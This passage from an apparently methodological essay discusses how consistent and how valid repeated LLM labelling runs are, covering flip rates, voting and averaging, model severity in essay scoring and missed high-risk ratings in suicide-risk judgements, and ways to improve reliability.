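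This approach is the most defensible of the four because it bases the required reliability on the consequences of unreliable labels. Its weakness is that the researcher must know in advance how the labels will be used, and people often reuse published labels for purposes the original team never considered. Releasing the labels from every run lets later users calculate the reliability they need to know for their own purposes.

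### Flips as noise or as information

So far a flip has counted as an error, which is reasonable if the reply has a correct label that the model sometimes misses. But if the reply is borderline, "sometimes yes" may be the most accurate description.

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* treats recurring labels as the trustworthy ones. The researchers kept a label only if it appeared in at least four of five runs, because they considered a simple majority too weak. Excluding texts without a clear result left 2,369 of 2,530 texts for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5, and 1,888 for GPT-4o at 0.7. The researchers had good reason to look for an alternative to the existing human labels, since the two original annotators had agreed on only about a third of the texts they both labelled.

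They then trained a smaller model on each set of labels. The models trained on GPT's labels scored higher than those trained on human labels, but each model was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on. A consistent labeller is easier to imitate, whether or not it is right, so the higher scores don't show which labels are better. The researchers also asked experts to compare the labels, but the experts had no clear preference and often disagreed with one another.

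The four-of-five rule is also a weak test for yes/no labels. If the model labels a reply by coin toss, the reply still has a 37.5% chance of getting the same label in at least four of five runs. Requiring all five to match lowers that chance to about 6%.

Dropping unstable items can also change the result. In the running example, 80 of 300 replies to complaints flipped, compared with 40 of 700 routine replies. If half the flips in each group went each way, a single run would label 70% of the replies to complaints and 21% of the routine ones condescending, a gap of 49 percentage points. Among the replies with two matching labels, the figures are 77% and 20%, a gap of 58 points. Dropping the unstable replies exaggerates the difference because it leaves out those the model labelled inconsistently.

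*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the opposite treatment of variation in human labels. It prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right, and it attributes much of the variation to ambiguous texts or to questions with several correct answers. On this view, keeping only one label per text discards information.

There is moderate evidence that when people change their label for an item, the change tells us something about the item. In the hate speech study, the texts that different people disagreed on were usually also the ones on which individuals contradicted themselves (correlation 0.62). The data did not support a further hypothesis by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, that an item should be subjective if people disagree with one another but are each consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict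 themselves. Two researchers who sorted the items into "subjective", "ambiguous" and "straightforward" hardly agreed with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and the categories they settled on did not predict how much people agreed with one another or with themselves.

For models, the link between flips and human disagreement needs checking each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier's models were generally least consistent when they rated the fluency of summaries, while human experts disagreed most about relevance. Alpha falls when nearly all the summaries are about equally fluent, which may explain some of that mismatch. But a model can also give the same label on every run to a reply that divides people evenly. Comparing the flip rate on contested and uncontested items, as described earlier, shows whether this happens.

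### Consistent and wrong

Meeting a consistency requirement, however high, does not show that the labels are right. *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, a guide to designing health questionnaires, cites a common reliability criterion of 0.70 and adds that such figures are not evidence of validity. Sunkavalli's essay audit shows how much reliability and validity can differ.

Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli registered several hypotheses, including that repeated scoring would make the models reliable and that it would make them as accurate as a trained person. The first of these held, as nine of the twelve models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring of each Portuguese essay and the other three needed two. The second did not hold when Sunkavalli compared the best model's typical error with the typical gap between two trained people who had scored every essay in a separate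 English set. The model's error was smaller than that gap on one of four groups of essays and larger on the other three.

Severity was part of the problem. All twelve models ranked the Portuguese essays about equally well, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale:

| Model | Scorings needed to reach 0.80 | Average difference from human scores | Typical error |
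|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 | −23 | 165 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | +30 | 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | −147 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | −189 | 243 |

Nova 2 Lite was one of the least consistent models but had one of the smallest errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent after one scoring and had the largest error. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are an imperfect reference for how severe a model is, but the 219-point spread between models does not depend on them.

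Such differences matter when a score decides something. With a pass mark of 600, the severe model Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. Further runs could not have corrected this severity. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the model's average severity and adjusted its scores by that amount. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of essays, but wrongful passes reached 16%. Averaged over all the models, the same correction lowered the typical error only from 191 to 160 points, so much of the error had other causes.

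Among the four models judging suicide risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most with the clinicians' majority, at 0.82, and had an alpha of 0.97 across its own repeated runs. It also missed 24 of the 106 ratings that the majority had marked "high potential for harm", more than any other model. GPT-5.2 was less consistent, with an alpha of 0.93, but missed 16, so it was the better judge for finding dangerous chatbot behaviour.

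### When reliability falls short

If the consistency is too low for the planned use, the question itself is the easiest thing to check. Results from human raters suggest that better instructions and practice help. In the collection of rated summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, the human experts' agreement rose from 0.41 in their first round to 0.71 in their second. Rewriting "Is this reply condescending?" as a description of what to look for, such as explaining something the customer has already shown they understand, could also make a model more consistent. Other prompt changes may do little. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that neither adding examples nor asking the models to reason step by step improved consistency.

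A definition can also become too narrow. If the prompt defined condescension as the use of "as I explained above", the labels would be almost perfectly consistent but would miss most condescending replies. After any rewrite, the researcher should compare the labels with human judgements again, because the new definition may have raised kappa but made the labels less valid.

Another option is to ask the model for fewer distinctions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, tested whether models could reproduce experts' judgements of biomedical articles. After training on examples, the best model distinguished recommended from unrecommended articles with more than 80% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed below 50% when sorting recommended articles into "good", "very good" and "exceptional", where guessing would give 33%. These figures measure accuracy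 rather than reliability, and two categories are easier to guess than three, but extra categories are seldom useful if the model cannot assign them accurately.

Averaging and voting reduce the random part of the inconsistency. By the Spearman–Brown formula, Qwen 3's reliability of 0.56 on conversations would reach 0.80 if four runs were averaged, while Llama 3.1's 0.27 would need about twelve. Accuracy improves much less. For judgements of the faithfulness of summaries, a majority vote over three runs raised Llama's accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4%, the DeepSeek-R1 model's from 69.8% to 72.3% and Qwen's from 79.4% to 80.6%. Zhang and Martinez found that voting does little to correct errors a model repeats.

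The researcher can also send the unstable items to people. In the running example, that would be 120 of the 1,000 replies, and a third or fourth run would catch more. Each of these replies needs several people, because one person's opinion on it is not much steadier than the model's. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found that people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time on the study's contested items. The same people should also judge a random sample of the stable replies, because checking only the unstable ones misses mistakes the model makes consistently. Most of the harmful ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed were probably stable across its five runs, so a search for flips would not have found them.

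Finally, the researcher can report the share of runs that gave each label, such as "condescending in 7 of 10 runs". Using these shares in place of single labels recovers much of the lost correlation with workload and avoids forcing borderline replies into a category. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the share, as the 95% interval for 7 of 10 is 40% to 89%.

The share describes the model's behaviour at one temperature, not how many people would find the reply condescending. For the borderline reply with a score gap of 0.4, the long-run share of "yes" would be 69% at a temperature of 0.5, 60% at 1 and 55% at 2, with the same text and model. To read the share as a level of human opinion, the researcher needs a few hundred replies that several people have labelled. The researcher can then check whether about 70% of people call a reply condescending when its share is near 70%.
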